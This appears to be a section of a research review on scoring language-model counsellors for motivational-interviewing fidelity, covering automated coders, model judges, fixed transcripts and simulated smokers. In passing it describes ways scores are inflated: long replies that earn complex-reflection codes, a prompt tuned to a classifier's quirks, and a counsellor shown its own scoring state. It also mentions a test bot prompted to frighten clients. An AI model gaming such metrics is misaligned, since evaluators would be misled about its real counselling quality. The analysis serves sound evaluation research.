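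This complicates using the MITI to measure steering, because the only scores that measure direction, the two technical ratings, are also global ratings.

### How a language model codes a session

Older automated coders had to learn from large sets of examples. Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, trained a classifier on 23,982 messages from a Dutch suicide-prevention helpline, which had taken researchers four months to code by hand. The classifier's kappa was 0.69 for counsellors' messages and 0.55 for clients'. A large language model can code such messages from written instructions.

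Ali and colleagues built such a system, AutoMISC, to code the conversations between smokers and their counselling chatbot. It follows the MISC, the older code that covers both speakers, and works in three steps:

1. A language model splits each turn into utterances. "You want to take the tablets, but you hate being dizzy" becomes two.
2. The model assigns a code to each utterance, with the preceding turns included in its prompt as context.
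3. The program adds up the codes and computes summary scores, such as the ratio of reflections to questions and the share of the client's motivational statements that favour change.

Earlier turns help mainly with coding the counsellor, since the client may have given permission for advice several turns before. Ali (2025) tested a later version of AutoMISC in a master's thesis, *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*. Accuracy on counsellor codes rose until the prompt included two or three earlier turns, then levelled off or fell. Extra context did little for client codes. The model did better when it first chose a broad category, such as "question", and then a specific code within it.

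To validate the original version of AutoMISC, Ali and colleagues used four human annotators and ten transcripts with 821 utterances, 580 of them from the chatbot. Fleiss' kappa across all four annotators was 0.68 for counsellor codes and 0.67 for client codes. AutoMISC's kappas with the two expert clinicians were 0.63 and 0.58 for the chatbot's utterances, and 0.63 and 0.69 for the smokers'. All of these kappas were calculated using broad categories, five for the counsellor and three for the client.

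The thesis reports a validation set of the same size but describes the annotators differently, as four students with no formal training in MI. After coding the first five transcripts, they met expert clinicians for two hours to settle their disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa for the detailed counsellor codes rose from 0.54 on those transcripts to 0.70 on the next five. Some of the agreement between coders therefore comes from practising together.

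AutoMISC probably does less well on new material than on these 821 utterances, because Ali used them to revise its instructions. On a separate set of 133 transcripts coded by other researchers, its kappa for client talk was 0.51, and it matched the counsellor codes in 65% of turns. Differences between the two coding schemes explain some of that drop.

The validation set also contained almost no open persuasion or confrontation. The human annotators found only two counsellor utterances that went against MI, and AutoMISC recognised one of them. Better evidence comes from 258 other sessions that experts had rated as high or low quality. The share of behaviour that AutoMISC coded as MI-consistent was enough to sort 87% of them correctly. AutoMISC can evidently distinguish good counselling from bad, but nobody has shown that it can detect an isolated lapse by a skilled chatbot.

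AutoMISC also overcounts complex reflections. Of 134 utterances that people coded as simple reflections, it labelled 39 as complex. The share of the chatbot's reflections coded as complex was 24% with human coders and 44% with AutoMISC. The MITI threshold for "fair" practice is 40%, so the chatbot would meet it only if AutoMISC did the coding.

### A model and two people code the same sessions

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a language model could check the delivery of a Colombian programme that uses MI to prevent substance use among adolescents. Certified facilitators held two practice sessions in Spanish with a chatbot playing a teenager. Two other certified facilitators and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, coded the 72 messages from these sessions.

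| Code | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between GPT-4.1 and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a person on the codes that people find easy. Reflections were too rare for firm conclusions, and the plausible range for the human kappa on complex reflections was 0.10 to 1.00. By contrast, the version of AutoMISC that ran on GPT-4.1 found too many complex reflections, so the same model can err in opposite directions depending on its instructions and the material.

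The coders also filled in a 21-item checklist of the programme's steps for each session. GPT-4.1 agreed with one human coder (kappa 0.67) more closely than the two human coders agreed with each other (0.53), but its kappa with the other was only 0.26. It was also more lenient in the second session, where it ticked 20 of the 21 items and the human coders ticked 16 and 17. Cardozo and colleagues suggest having a model do the first round of coding and leaving reflections and other hard judgements to people.

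### Consistent scores that differ from the experts'

A model can give the same transcript the same score every time and still be wrong. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, therefore measured consistency between runs separately from agreement with experts. They used 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, in which language models from 2024 played both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions on the MITI's four global scales and on overall quality, with eight to ten experts per session. Four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) then rated every session three times.

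The models' repeated ratings were very consistent on Partnership, with ICCs from 0.90 to 0.95, but less so on Softening Sustain Talk, where ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. The experts agreed with one another far less. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on most scales, and 0.03 on Softening Sustain Talk. Averaging the experts' ratings raised the ICC to about 0.8, except on Softening Sustain Talk, where it was only 0.30.

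All four models scored sessions higher than the expert panel did on two scales, by 0.9 to 1.5 points for Softening Sustain Talk and by 1.2 to 1.9 points for overall quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one group of six sessions a 5 for overall quality in all 18 of its ratings, while the experts' average was 3.25. The models often cited a respectful tone, clear structure and quick progress to a plan as strengths when explaining their scores. The experts complained of directive counselling and shallow reflection of feelings.

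The experts are an imperfect standard because they had not trained together as MITI coders. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the models may have followed the manual's benefit-of-the-doubt rule more closely than the experts did on Softening Sustain Talk. But that can't explain the gap in overall quality, which isn't a MITI scale.

### When a model grades a model

Models may agree with one another without being right if they are biased towards the same style. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) had two models from different families grade replies to sustain talk for keeping to the goal of change and for respecting the client. The weighted kappas between the models were 0.73 and 0.74, respectively. Among three people with two years of counselling training, the kappas averaged only 0.13 and 0.42. Between a model and the consensus of the three people, they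 were 0.38 and 0.54.

These results don't prove a shared bias, because models may apply written rules more uniformly than people do. Chen and colleagues greatly improved the models' agreement on the first scale by requiring them to quote the words that kept the conversation on change. The human coders disagreed most about whether pushing an agenda counts as keeping to the goal, a distinction that matters a great deal for measuring steering.

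Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model judges favour their own writing and longer answers, and are influenced by the order of the answers. The Japanese study, however, shows no visible favouritism towards a judge's own family. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus had each played the counsellor with the same structured instructions, and the experts rated their sessions almost equally overall (3.22 and 3.25). GPT-5.5 rated the Claude sessions 0.55 points higher, about the same margin as Fable 5. All four judges preferred the Claude sessions, though Gemini did so only slightly. This looks more like a shared preference than favouritism, but with six sessions from each counsellor, it could also be chance.

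Judges with stable scores can still rank counsellors in the wrong order. The experts rated GPT-4-turbo's overall quality at 2.39 with minimal instructions and 3.22 with structured ones, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored the minimal version about half a point higher than the structured one.

Many automated evaluations also use only part of the MITI. Kiuchi and colleagues collected global ratings but no behaviour counts, while AutoMISC and Cardozo and colleagues' coder produce counts but no global ratings. A judge that gives only global ratings does not have to record each instance of Persuade or Confront, so a brief lapse may not affect the scores. None of these studies measured how much leaving out part of the instrument changes the results.

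The effect of coding from text, without hearing the speaker, is also untested. Ali and colleagues warn that reflections are harder to tell from questions without intonation. AutoMISC didn't mistake any of the 134 simple reflections for questions, but this doesn't show whether hearing the speech would have changed the coding, because the human annotators were reading the same text. With a text chatbot, the coder sees everything the client saw. The problem is greater when researchers compare a chatbot with human counsellors whose speech has been transcribed, because only the counsellors' sessions have lost tone of voice.

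### How much of a gap could be coder error

All the judges in the Japanese study scored the same sessions, so their scores can be used to estimate the error in a comparison. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's technical score under each set of instructions, calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Minimal instructions | Structured instructions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.71 | 3.31 | 0.60 |
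| GPT-5.5 | 3.99 | 4.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.50 | 4.71 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.17 | 3.74 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.18 | 3.89 | 0.71 |

If two models' scores come from studies with different coders, coder error alone could explain a full-point difference on the technical score. Using the same judge for both models cancels out any constant tendency to score too high, but the measured difference can still be off by about 0.6 points in either direction. AutoMISC's results suggest that changing the coder can shift the share of reflections coded as complex by 20 percentage points.

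Scoring more sessions reduces random error but not a judge's consistent bias toward one model's style. A single rating on most of the scales is typically off by about 0.8 points, based on the spread of the experts' ratings. If a different expert rated each of 20 sessions per model, the random error in the gap between two models' average scores would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

The MITI's "fair" and "good" thresholds for the technical score are only one point apart. With minimal instructions, GPT-4-turbo scored below "fair" when experts rated it and within a hundredth of a point of "good" when GPT-5.5 rated it.

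## Scores language models obtain on fixed transcripts and in role-play

Researchers often score language models as motivational interviewing (MI) counsellors in one of two settings. Either the model rewrites the counsellor's lines in the transcript of an existing session, or it chats with people playing clients. Models have earned high fidelity scores in both settings, sometimes higher than those of human counsellors, but the client's lines in an existing transcript stay the same whatever the model writes.

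### Ten models in a psychiatrist's place

Jha and colleagues, who work at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, ran a large test with existing transcripts. They chose ten models from LMArena, a public leaderboard of chatbots, as it stood in May 2025. Three were proprietary (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) and seven had openly available weights, among them Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each model took over the counsellor's side of a session in four steps:

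1. The researchers kept the opening of the session, about two exchanges, unchanged.
2. At the counsellor's next turn, the model received the original conversation up to that point, along with instructions on MI, and wrote one reply.
3. The reply went into a new transcript, but the model never received it back. At the following turn it got the original counsellor's words instead.
4. Two coders scored the finished transcripts with the MITI, without knowing who or what had written the counsellor's lines.

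The researchers wrote 96 of the transcripts, all about alcohol or tobacco, using training videos and their memories of conversations with clients. Aishwariya Jha, an addiction psychiatrist, then rewrote the counsellor's lines to follow MI as closely as she could, with no time limit. The other 34 transcripts came from recorded sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and real patients, most of whom wanted help with drinking or opioids. These were much longer, with a median of about 63 counsellor turns, compared with 12 in the written transcripts.

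On the handcrafted transcripts, all ten models reached the MITI's "good" level for the technical score, the relational score and the share of complex reflections. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had a median ratio of reflections to questions above the "good" level of 2:1. The coders found no open persuasion or confrontation by any model, but Jha's own lines contained more affirmations, invitations to collaborate and reminders of the client's autonomy than any model's.

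To compare the counsellors overall, Jha and colleagues ranked them on each transcript by technical score, relational score, share of complex reflections, ratio of reflections to questions, and median number of words per turn, where fewer was better. They averaged the five ranks and then ranked the averages. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models on the handcrafted set, where they sometimes beat the psychiatrist.

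The researchers then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Gemma 3 on the clinical transcripts. Gemini ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models made at least 2.8 reflections per question, and the psychiatrist made 1.2. The models' turns were also longer, with medians of 27 words for Gemini, 45 for Gemma and 46 for Grok, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist.

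The penalty for length did little to offset this. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so the psychiatrist gained only one place on one of the five measures for being 20 words briefer than Gemini. A counsellor who had the shortest turns but came last of four on the other four measures would have an average rank of (1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5, or 3.4.

### How long replies raise the scores

Since a turn earns at most one reflection code in the MITI, and a single complex reflection is enough to make that code complex, a longer turn has more chances to earn the better code. Suppose that each reflective statement has a probability of 0.39 of being complex, which is the psychiatrist's share in the clinical sessions. For a turn with n reflective statements, the probability that at least one is complex is:

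P(turn earns a complex code) = 1 − (1 − 0.39)ⁿ

| Reflective statements in the turn | Probability of a complex code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.86 |

This illustration assumes that the statements are independent, though a speaker who has just made one complex reflection may well be more likely to make another. It still shows that a counsellor could double the share of complex reflections by talking three times as long, with no gain in skill.

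Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the same assumptions, a counsellor would need about seven reflective statements per turn to reach 96%, and few replies of 27 to 46 words contain that many. With three statements per turn, each would need a 0.66 probability of being complex to reach the same figure. So the models probably interpreted more than the psychiatrist did, but by much less than the raw shares suggest.

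Long turns also help with the ratio of reflections to questions, because coders also count questions at most once per turn. A counsellor who reflects in every turn scores at least 1:1, the "fair" level, even if every turn ends with a question. Someone who speaks seven words at a time usually has to choose between reflecting, asking a question and just showing that they are listening.

In one clinical session, a patient whose father had been a heavy drinker said he hadn't touched alcohol until he graduated, and had been more interested in sport. The psychiatrist answered "Okay", which receives no code. Gemini's reply described "a very conscious choice" by the patient to take a different direction from his father. Jha and colleagues accept that the models' lead may be partly a "measurement artefact" of this kind, since "yeah" can be a more natural and helpful response than a complex reflection.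 They also call the models' share of complex reflections unnaturally high.

### A client who cannot be influenced

If persuasive capacity is the difference a system makes to what people decide, every model has zero effect on a fixed transcript, because the patient says the same things and makes the same decision whichever model supplies the counsellor's replies. The three models could still receive technical scores above 4 on the clinical sessions, as they did, because the technical ratings are based on the counsellor's effort, whether or not the client responds.

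The psychiatrist had also helped elicit some of the change talk that the models reflected, by asking the questions that the patient was answering and keeping the session on its subject. The models' own questions went unanswered. When the same patient described his mother's move to a palliative ward, Grok asked how he had been coping. His next line, "That's where everything started", was a reply to the psychiatrist, who had said only "Okay". A model's mistakes also could not build up, because each turn started from the psychiatrist's version of the conversation.

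Models behave differently when they lead a session. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, as therapists. Each model first continued transcripts of human therapy sessions, one turn at a time, and then led whole sessions with a simulated patient. When GPT 5.6 Terra led, it asked questions about half as often and about three times as often reflected or validated what the patient had said. The models continued exercises that a human therapist had begun but hardly ever started one themselves.

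These were sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy and related methods, which Baldo and colleagues coded with their own ten categories, so the results don't convert into MITI scores. The results suggest that a fixed transcript can distort a model's scores in either direction. A model that reflects more and asks fewer questions when it leads the conversation would get a higher ratio of reflections to questions than its fixed-transcript score implies. The category closest to encouraging change talk might have shown whether models also steer more when they lead, but the psychologists who checked the coding agreed on it too rarely for its results to be very informative.

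In their prompt, Jha and colleagues also explained much of what the MITI rewards. They defined change talk and sustain talk, explained reflections and affirmations, and listed signs of a successful session, including more change talk and less sustain talk as the discussion went on. They instructed the model to summarize selectively to highlight change talk, and warned against ending every reply with a question. The scores therefore show how well a model can apply the method after detailed instruction, but not how much of the method it had already learned or whether it would behave this way unprompted.

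The comparison with people is also too narrow to establish what trained counsellors in general would score, because the models were compared only with a psychiatrist's live sessions in one set and a psychiatrist's polished writing in the other. Jha wrote the reference answers for the handcrafted set and was also one of the two coders. Even with the labels hidden, she would have recognised some of her own lines, which could have made her score them more generously or more strictly. In the clinical set, the human's replies had a median length of seven words, which would have let any coder identify them.

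The ICCs for the two coders' agreement on the global ratings were high (0.86 to 0.90), partly because Jha and colleagues calculated them on 100 transcripts that included 15 in which Gemini was instructed to lecture and confront the client. Including deliberately bad sessions widens the real differences between sessions, which raises the ICC. The coders gave exactly the same rating about two thirds of the time.

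### Resemblance to human therapists

Jha and colleagues also tested whether psychiatrists could tell a model's lines from a colleague's. Two psychiatrists who had not taken part in the coding read three versions of the handcrafted transcripts, with the counsellor's lines written by Jha, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 3. They knew that a model had written the counsellor's lines in two thirds of the transcripts. They attributed 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of Jha's to a model.

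Their overall accuracy was 56%. Jha and colleagues compare this with 67%, which a reader would get by answering "model" every time. A fairer comparison is with someone who guesses at random but says "model" as often as these two did, and who would be right about 52% of the time. The usual measure of such discrimination is d-prime, which converts the rates of correct and false "model" answers to a normal scale and takes the difference:

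d-prime = z(share of model transcripts called "model") − z(share of human transcripts called "model")

The psychiatrists' d-prime was 0.17 for Gemini and 0.25 for Gemma, where 0 means that a reader can't tell the model's lines from the human ones. The two psychiatrists agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. But the human lines in this test were carefully written prose, and the psychiatrist's "okay" and "no dilution?" from the clinical sessions would have been much easier to identify as human. Sounding human may help a system win trust, but the psychiatrists judged only authorship, so the test didn't measure whether the lines would affect anyone's decision to drink.

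Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, automatically measured how closely an OpenAI model's replies resembled those of human therapists. They used 154 publicly available MI sessions, many of them demonstrations or role-plays, with 3,706 therapist turns in total. At each turn, the model received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply, which they compared with the therapist's. They used the MITI only to select high-quality sessions, not to score the model.

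The first measure was cosine similarity. A program turns the model's reply and the therapist's reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so that 1 means the same meaning and 0 means none in common. The average was 0.29. The second measure was DeepEval, in which a language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the reply fits the context. The average was 0.72. The correlation between the two measures was −0.01, so a reply's similarity to the therapist's did not predict its DeepEval score.

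It is hard to say whether 0.29 is low, because two good therapists might differ just as much in answering the same client, and Teferra and colleagues had no second therapist to compare. They also report that resemblance declined as sessions went on and suggest that the model may lose track of the conversation. The decline was 0.0005 per turn, or about 0.01 over an average session of 24 turns. The difference was clearer in style, as the model wrote much longer replies, full of empathy and reflection, while therapists more often clarified a point, asked a direct question or closed the session. Venkat Bhat, the senior author, told the University of Toronto that "sounds supportive" is not the same as "safe and effective therapy".

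In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve GPT-4's replies with a better prompt. They measured "user-perceived quality" with a classifier, without collecting ratings from users. They started with 133 transcripts of demonstration videos labelled high or low quality, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 598, and trained the classifier to predict the label from word categories, punctuation and counselling techniques. They then applied it to 632 replies from each source.

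| Source of the replies | Judged high quality |
|---|---|
| Human therapists | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 with the tailored prompt | 46.8% |
| GPT-4 with the standard prompt | 38.5% |

Despite the title, the therapists still did significantly better than GPT-4 with the tailored prompt. The improvement from 38.5% to 46.8% is also doubtful evidence of better counselling, because Huang and colleagues built the tailored prompt from the features that the classifier favoured. Some of these make sense in MI, such as giving less unsolicited advice, and GPT-4 did give less. Others were quirks of the data. An auditor who used a classifier like this could end up measuring punctuation, because apostrophes counted against a reply. The prompt therefore discouraged them, and GPT-4's use of them fell by 0.73 standard deviations.

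### People playing the client

In role-play, the client can respond to what the model writes. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged only 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". Kiuchi and colleagues had experts rate Japanese sessions in which one model counselled another, and these also scored lower than Jha's models. Jha and colleagues suggest that simpler prompts and the Japanese language may explain the difference. The fixed client in Jha's study may also explain it, because the models in the other two studies had to conduct the conversation themselves. Differences between coders may also contribute, since they can shift a technical score by a full point.

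*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports high ratings for much smaller models in live conversations. The team had GPT-4 rewrite 2,040 Chinese counselling dialogues in the style of MI and used 2,000 of them to train three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Two of the researchers then played clients who wanted to lose weight, sleep better or use their phones less, and held ten conversations with each model. For comparison, the team took 30 human conversations from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed MI videos, and translated them into Chinese. Two graduate students coded all 60 conversations with the MITI.

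| Measure (averages) | The three models | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3.94 to 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Relational score | 3.61 to 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Complex reflections | 24% to 31% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Persuade codes per conversation | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 17 to 19 | 58 |
| Words per counsellor turn | 44 to 52 | 24 |

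The models matched the human counsellors on the global ratings but did worse on reflections, although their turns were about twice as long. A model can write long replies and still have a low share of complex reflections if it mostly repeats what the client says.

The table understates how much the models used open persuasion, because their conversations were short. Per 100 exchanges, the models received 13 to 21 Persuade codes and the human counsellors about 3. Hu and colleagues report the share of adherent behaviours among all adherent and non-adherent ones, which was similar for both groups (72% to 78% for the models and 73% for the humans). The models also affirmed and invited collaboration more often per exchange, which offset the persuasion in this measure. The persuasion did not lower their technical scores.

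Those technical scores carry little information in any case. One of the models, based on ChatGLM-4, received a 4 on all four global scales in every one of its ten conversations. The human counsellors' ratings varied by about a point, perhaps because AnnoMI includes demonstrations of poor counselling. Hu and colleagues also gave no MITI scores for the three models before training, so the study does not show how much the training improved them. The trained models' wording did come closer to GPT-4's rewritten dialogues, as one would expect after training on 2,000 of them.

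Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, counted what clients said in reply, which neither Jha nor Hu and colleagues did. They built Aimi, a coaching chatbot that runs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Before writing each reply, Aimi checks how far the session has progressed and then picks MI techniques suited to that point. Eighteen adults in Singapore played a physically inactive person in three text conversations of about 20 minutes each, one with Aimi, one with a scripted chatbot that offered set answers to click on, and one with a human coach. The coach was a novice who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher.

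One expert coded the transcripts with version 2.0 of the MISC, which covers the client as well as the counsellor. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Open questions, share of all questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Behaviour consistent with MI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
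| Client's change talk, share of change and sustain talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Only the differences in open questions and change talk between Aimi and the novice coach were statistically significant. The difference in change talk is the closest these studies come to evidence of influence, since participants said more in favour of exercise when they talked to Aimi. But they were acting, and 12 of the 18 already met the guidelines for physical activity. An actor asked a string of open questions about the benefits of exercise will naturally name some. Participants' median rating of how far each coach had motivated them was slightly higher for Aimi than for the novice (3.9 against 3.5 out of 5), but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

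Adherence to MI hardly distinguished the coaches. The scripted chatbot, Aimi and the novice all scored 100% on behaviour consistent with MI, even though the scripted chatbot made no complex reflections in at least half of its sessions. Shenoi and colleagues cite scores of 93% and 97% for two other chatbots, and the chatbot for smokers in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* reached 98%. A system can score this high just by never arguing, warning or giving unwanted advice.

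The frequent reflection that earns high scores could also put people off. Participants complained that Aimi kept repeating what they had said, and one said it "got kind of annoying after a while". Others wanted suggestions but got more questions. Shenoi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and engagement, and note that users of an earlier alcohol-counselling agent had the same complaint. If clients lose patience and leave, a model that reflects at every turn may have less influence than its scores suggest.

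### Few fidelity checks, and mostly on old models

Most chatbot studies published by early 2025 reported no fidelity scores. The scoping review by Karve and colleagues found that only 6 of 15 studies assessed fidelity, even by a generous count, and none of the six used the full MITI. In two of them, experts judged single reflections instead of whole conversations, and in one of these, 88% of GPT-4's reflections passed a checklist. In a third, experts rated GPT-4's answers about opioid treatment in pregnancy. A fourth adapted a questionnaire that clients fill in about their counsellor, and a fifth relied on users' feedback and a comparison with another chatbot. In the sixth, experts rated an alcohol-counselling agent on items modelled on the MITI's global scales.

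Nine of the 15 systems followed scripts, so even perfect fidelity checks would have provided little evidence about language models. None of the studies measured long-term behaviour.

Newer studies use better instruments but often test outdated models. Jha and colleagues' ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Llama 3.3 and two of the three models that Hu and colleagues trained came out in 2024, and Hu and colleagues' third model came out in 2023. Teferra and colleagues say they tested GPT-4o, but their version number belongs to GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model from July 2024. In *Testing Empathy in Machines*, Rodrigues, Azenha and colleagues (2026) still described GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as among the leading models in July 2026. Baldo and colleagues tested three much more recent models, but the study produced no MITI scores for them. Researchers can also now score models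 in conversations with simulated clients that respond, as in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026).

A newer model may not get the same scores, since its default style may be quite different. But with a good prompt, models from 2025 already scored above 4 out of 5 on the MITI's technical scale, and nearly all their reflections counted as complex. That leaves little room for higher scores, so a later model could be far better at changing people's minds and still score almost the same.

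## Tests with simulated clients

Many evaluators have a second language model play the client, because the client in a fixed transcript can't react to the counsellor and people who can are slow and expensive to recruit. The simulated client's replies depend on what the counsellor writes, so a test can record whether the client moves towards the goal as well as whether the counsellor followed MI. Evaluators can also reuse the same client with several counsellors, since it keeps no memory of earlier sessions, and they avoid exposing real people to bad counselling.

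### Three counsellors and two kinds of client

Jiading Zhu and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a test of this kind for smoking, which they describe in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. They limited it to "evoking", the part of MI in which the counsellor draws out both sides of the client's ambivalence and then strengthens the case for change. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played three counsellors:

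- MINA (for "MI non-adherent") is bad on purpose. Its prompt tells it to judge, pressure and frighten the client, and to press harder if the client hesitates.
- MIBot v6.3A is the chatbot that Ali, Mahmood and colleagues had already tried on 106 smokers. Its prompt describes MI skills and warns against planning too early.
- MI-Evoke has the same prompt as MIBot, but before each reply it also picks one or two techniques to suit the client's current state.

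GPT-5.2 also simulated the clients. Zhu and colleagues based them on 83 real smokers from the earlier MIBot study, using the transcripts to list each smoker's background, motivations for quitting, barriers to quitting and possible next steps. Every counsellor talked to two versions of each client.

The simpler version, the profile-only client, has the whole profile in its prompt from the start, as in most earlier studies. In the staged version, Evoke-Sim, the client model starts with only the smoker's background. A program then releases at most one further item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for that kind of item. The conversation has to pass through three stages:

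1. The client voices at least one motivation and one barrier.
2. The client's change score reaches 3.
3. The client discusses possible next steps and then makes a commitment to change, which is the end goal.

The change score covers the client's last ten turns:

change score = number of change talk statements − number of sustain talk statements

The staged client ends the conversation if the first stage lasts more than ten turns, if the counsellor asks for next steps or a commitment three times before the third stage, or if the change score falls too low. Whenever the counsellor confronts the client or persuades without permission, the program makes the client defend smoking or refuse to answer.

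The table shows how often each counsellor reached the end goal and how GPT-5.2 scored the conversations on the MITI. The technical and relational scores are calculated from the published averages.

| Client | Measure | MINA | MIBot | MI-Evoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-only | Reached the end goal | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| | Average of the four MITI ratings | 2.19 | 4.70 | 4.44 |
| | Technical score | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
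| | Relational score | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| | Reflections per question | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Staged | Reached the end goal | 0% | 23% | 99% |
| | Average of the four MITI ratings | 1.05 | 3.81 | 4.37 |
| | Technical score | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| | Relational score | 1.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| | Reflections per question | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

With the profile-only client, the choice of counsellor made little difference. Even MINA, which averaged 18.5 instances of open persuasion or confrontation per conversation, got 89% of clients to commit, and its clients ended with about the same change scores as the other two counsellors' clients.

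Tests with the staged client separated all three systems. MIBot focused too much on barriers. It drew out 90% of the clients' barriers but only 32% of their motivations, and every barrier a client voiced lowered the change score. MI-Evoke drew out about half of each.

Two features of the design make these gaps hard to interpret. MINA could hardly have scored above zero, because the program penalises the behaviour that MINA was prompted to produce. MI-Evoke had an advantage because the program that controlled the client gave it the client's stage and change score at every turn, so it could see how it was being scored.

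### Where the MITI fails to separate counsellors

MINA had the lowest MITI ratings with both kinds of client, but the other two counsellors' ratings were much closer together. With the staged client, MIBot and MI-Evoke were 0.56 points apart on the average of the four ratings, although MI-Evoke reached the end goal four times as often. With the profile-only client, MIBot scored slightly higher. MI-Evoke used slightly less open persuasion and confrontation, but both counsellors hardly ever used either. MIBot did better on the other behaviour measures, although it was less successful. With both kinds of client, it had more reflections per question and a higher share of complex reflections (96% against 86% with the staged client). Even MINA, which made few reflections, exceeded the MITI's threshold for "good" practice on this measure, with 65% of its reflections complex.

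Zhu and colleagues conclude that MITI metrics are insufficient by themselves. However, averaging the four ratings hides a difference. With the staged client, MIBot's technical score was only "fair" and MI-Evoke's was "good", while their relational scores were equal. The technical score, which covers steering, therefore did reflect the gap between them.

But the technical score also depended heavily on the client. MIBot's score fell from 4.7 to 3.4 when it faced the staged version of the same 83 smokers, and MINA's rating for Cultivating Change Talk fell from 3.94 to 1.06. That rating is supposed to reflect only the counsellor's effort, and MINA was told to browbeat people both times. The counsellors may have behaved differently with a harder client, but MINA's 3.94 suggests that the judge was giving it credit for the client's cooperation. An auditor who tests a model only on easy clients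 could therefore get a technical score more than a point too high.

### Synthetic twins of real smokers

Zafarullah Mahmood, who led the development of MIBot, tried to base simulated clients more closely on particular people. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision* (Mahmood, 2025) describes a first attempt that only told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a smoker in counselling. The model gave long speeches and was "overly agreeable and eager to change". Adding a backstory of failed attempts and scepticism raised its sustain talk to 44% of what it said, compared with 9% for a less resistant character. Yet a simulated week after one conversation, the resistant character's readiness to quit, which it rated out of 10, had risen by 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the other character.

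Mahmood then created a "doppelgänger" of each participant in the MIBot study, using a prompt that included details such as the person's age, sex and ratings of how important quitting was and how ready they felt to quit. Each doppelgänger talked to MIBot, and AutoMISC, the automated coder, calculated the share of the doppelgänger's motivational statements that favoured quitting. Mahmood compared these shares with those of the real participants using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two groups fall in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

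Mahmood's prompt gave each doppelgänger its human twin's share of change talk, in a line such as "You talk about changing your smoking behaviour 46% of the time." The correlation between the doppelgängers' shares and their twins' was 0.57 with that line and 0.22 without it. The 0.57 therefore shows mainly that a model can follow an instruction about how motivated to sound. The model didn't follow it very exactly, as the doppelgängers averaged 76% change talk and the real smokers 59%.

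Mahmood tested whether the doppelgängers responded to the quality of counselling by having 50 of them talk to both MIBot and a confrontational chatbot. Half were modelled on the smokers with the most change talk, and the other half on those with the least.

| Twins of | Change talk with MIBot | Change talk with the confrontational chatbot | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with the most change talk | 80% | 68% | 15% |
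| Smokers with the least | 48% | 22% | 54% |

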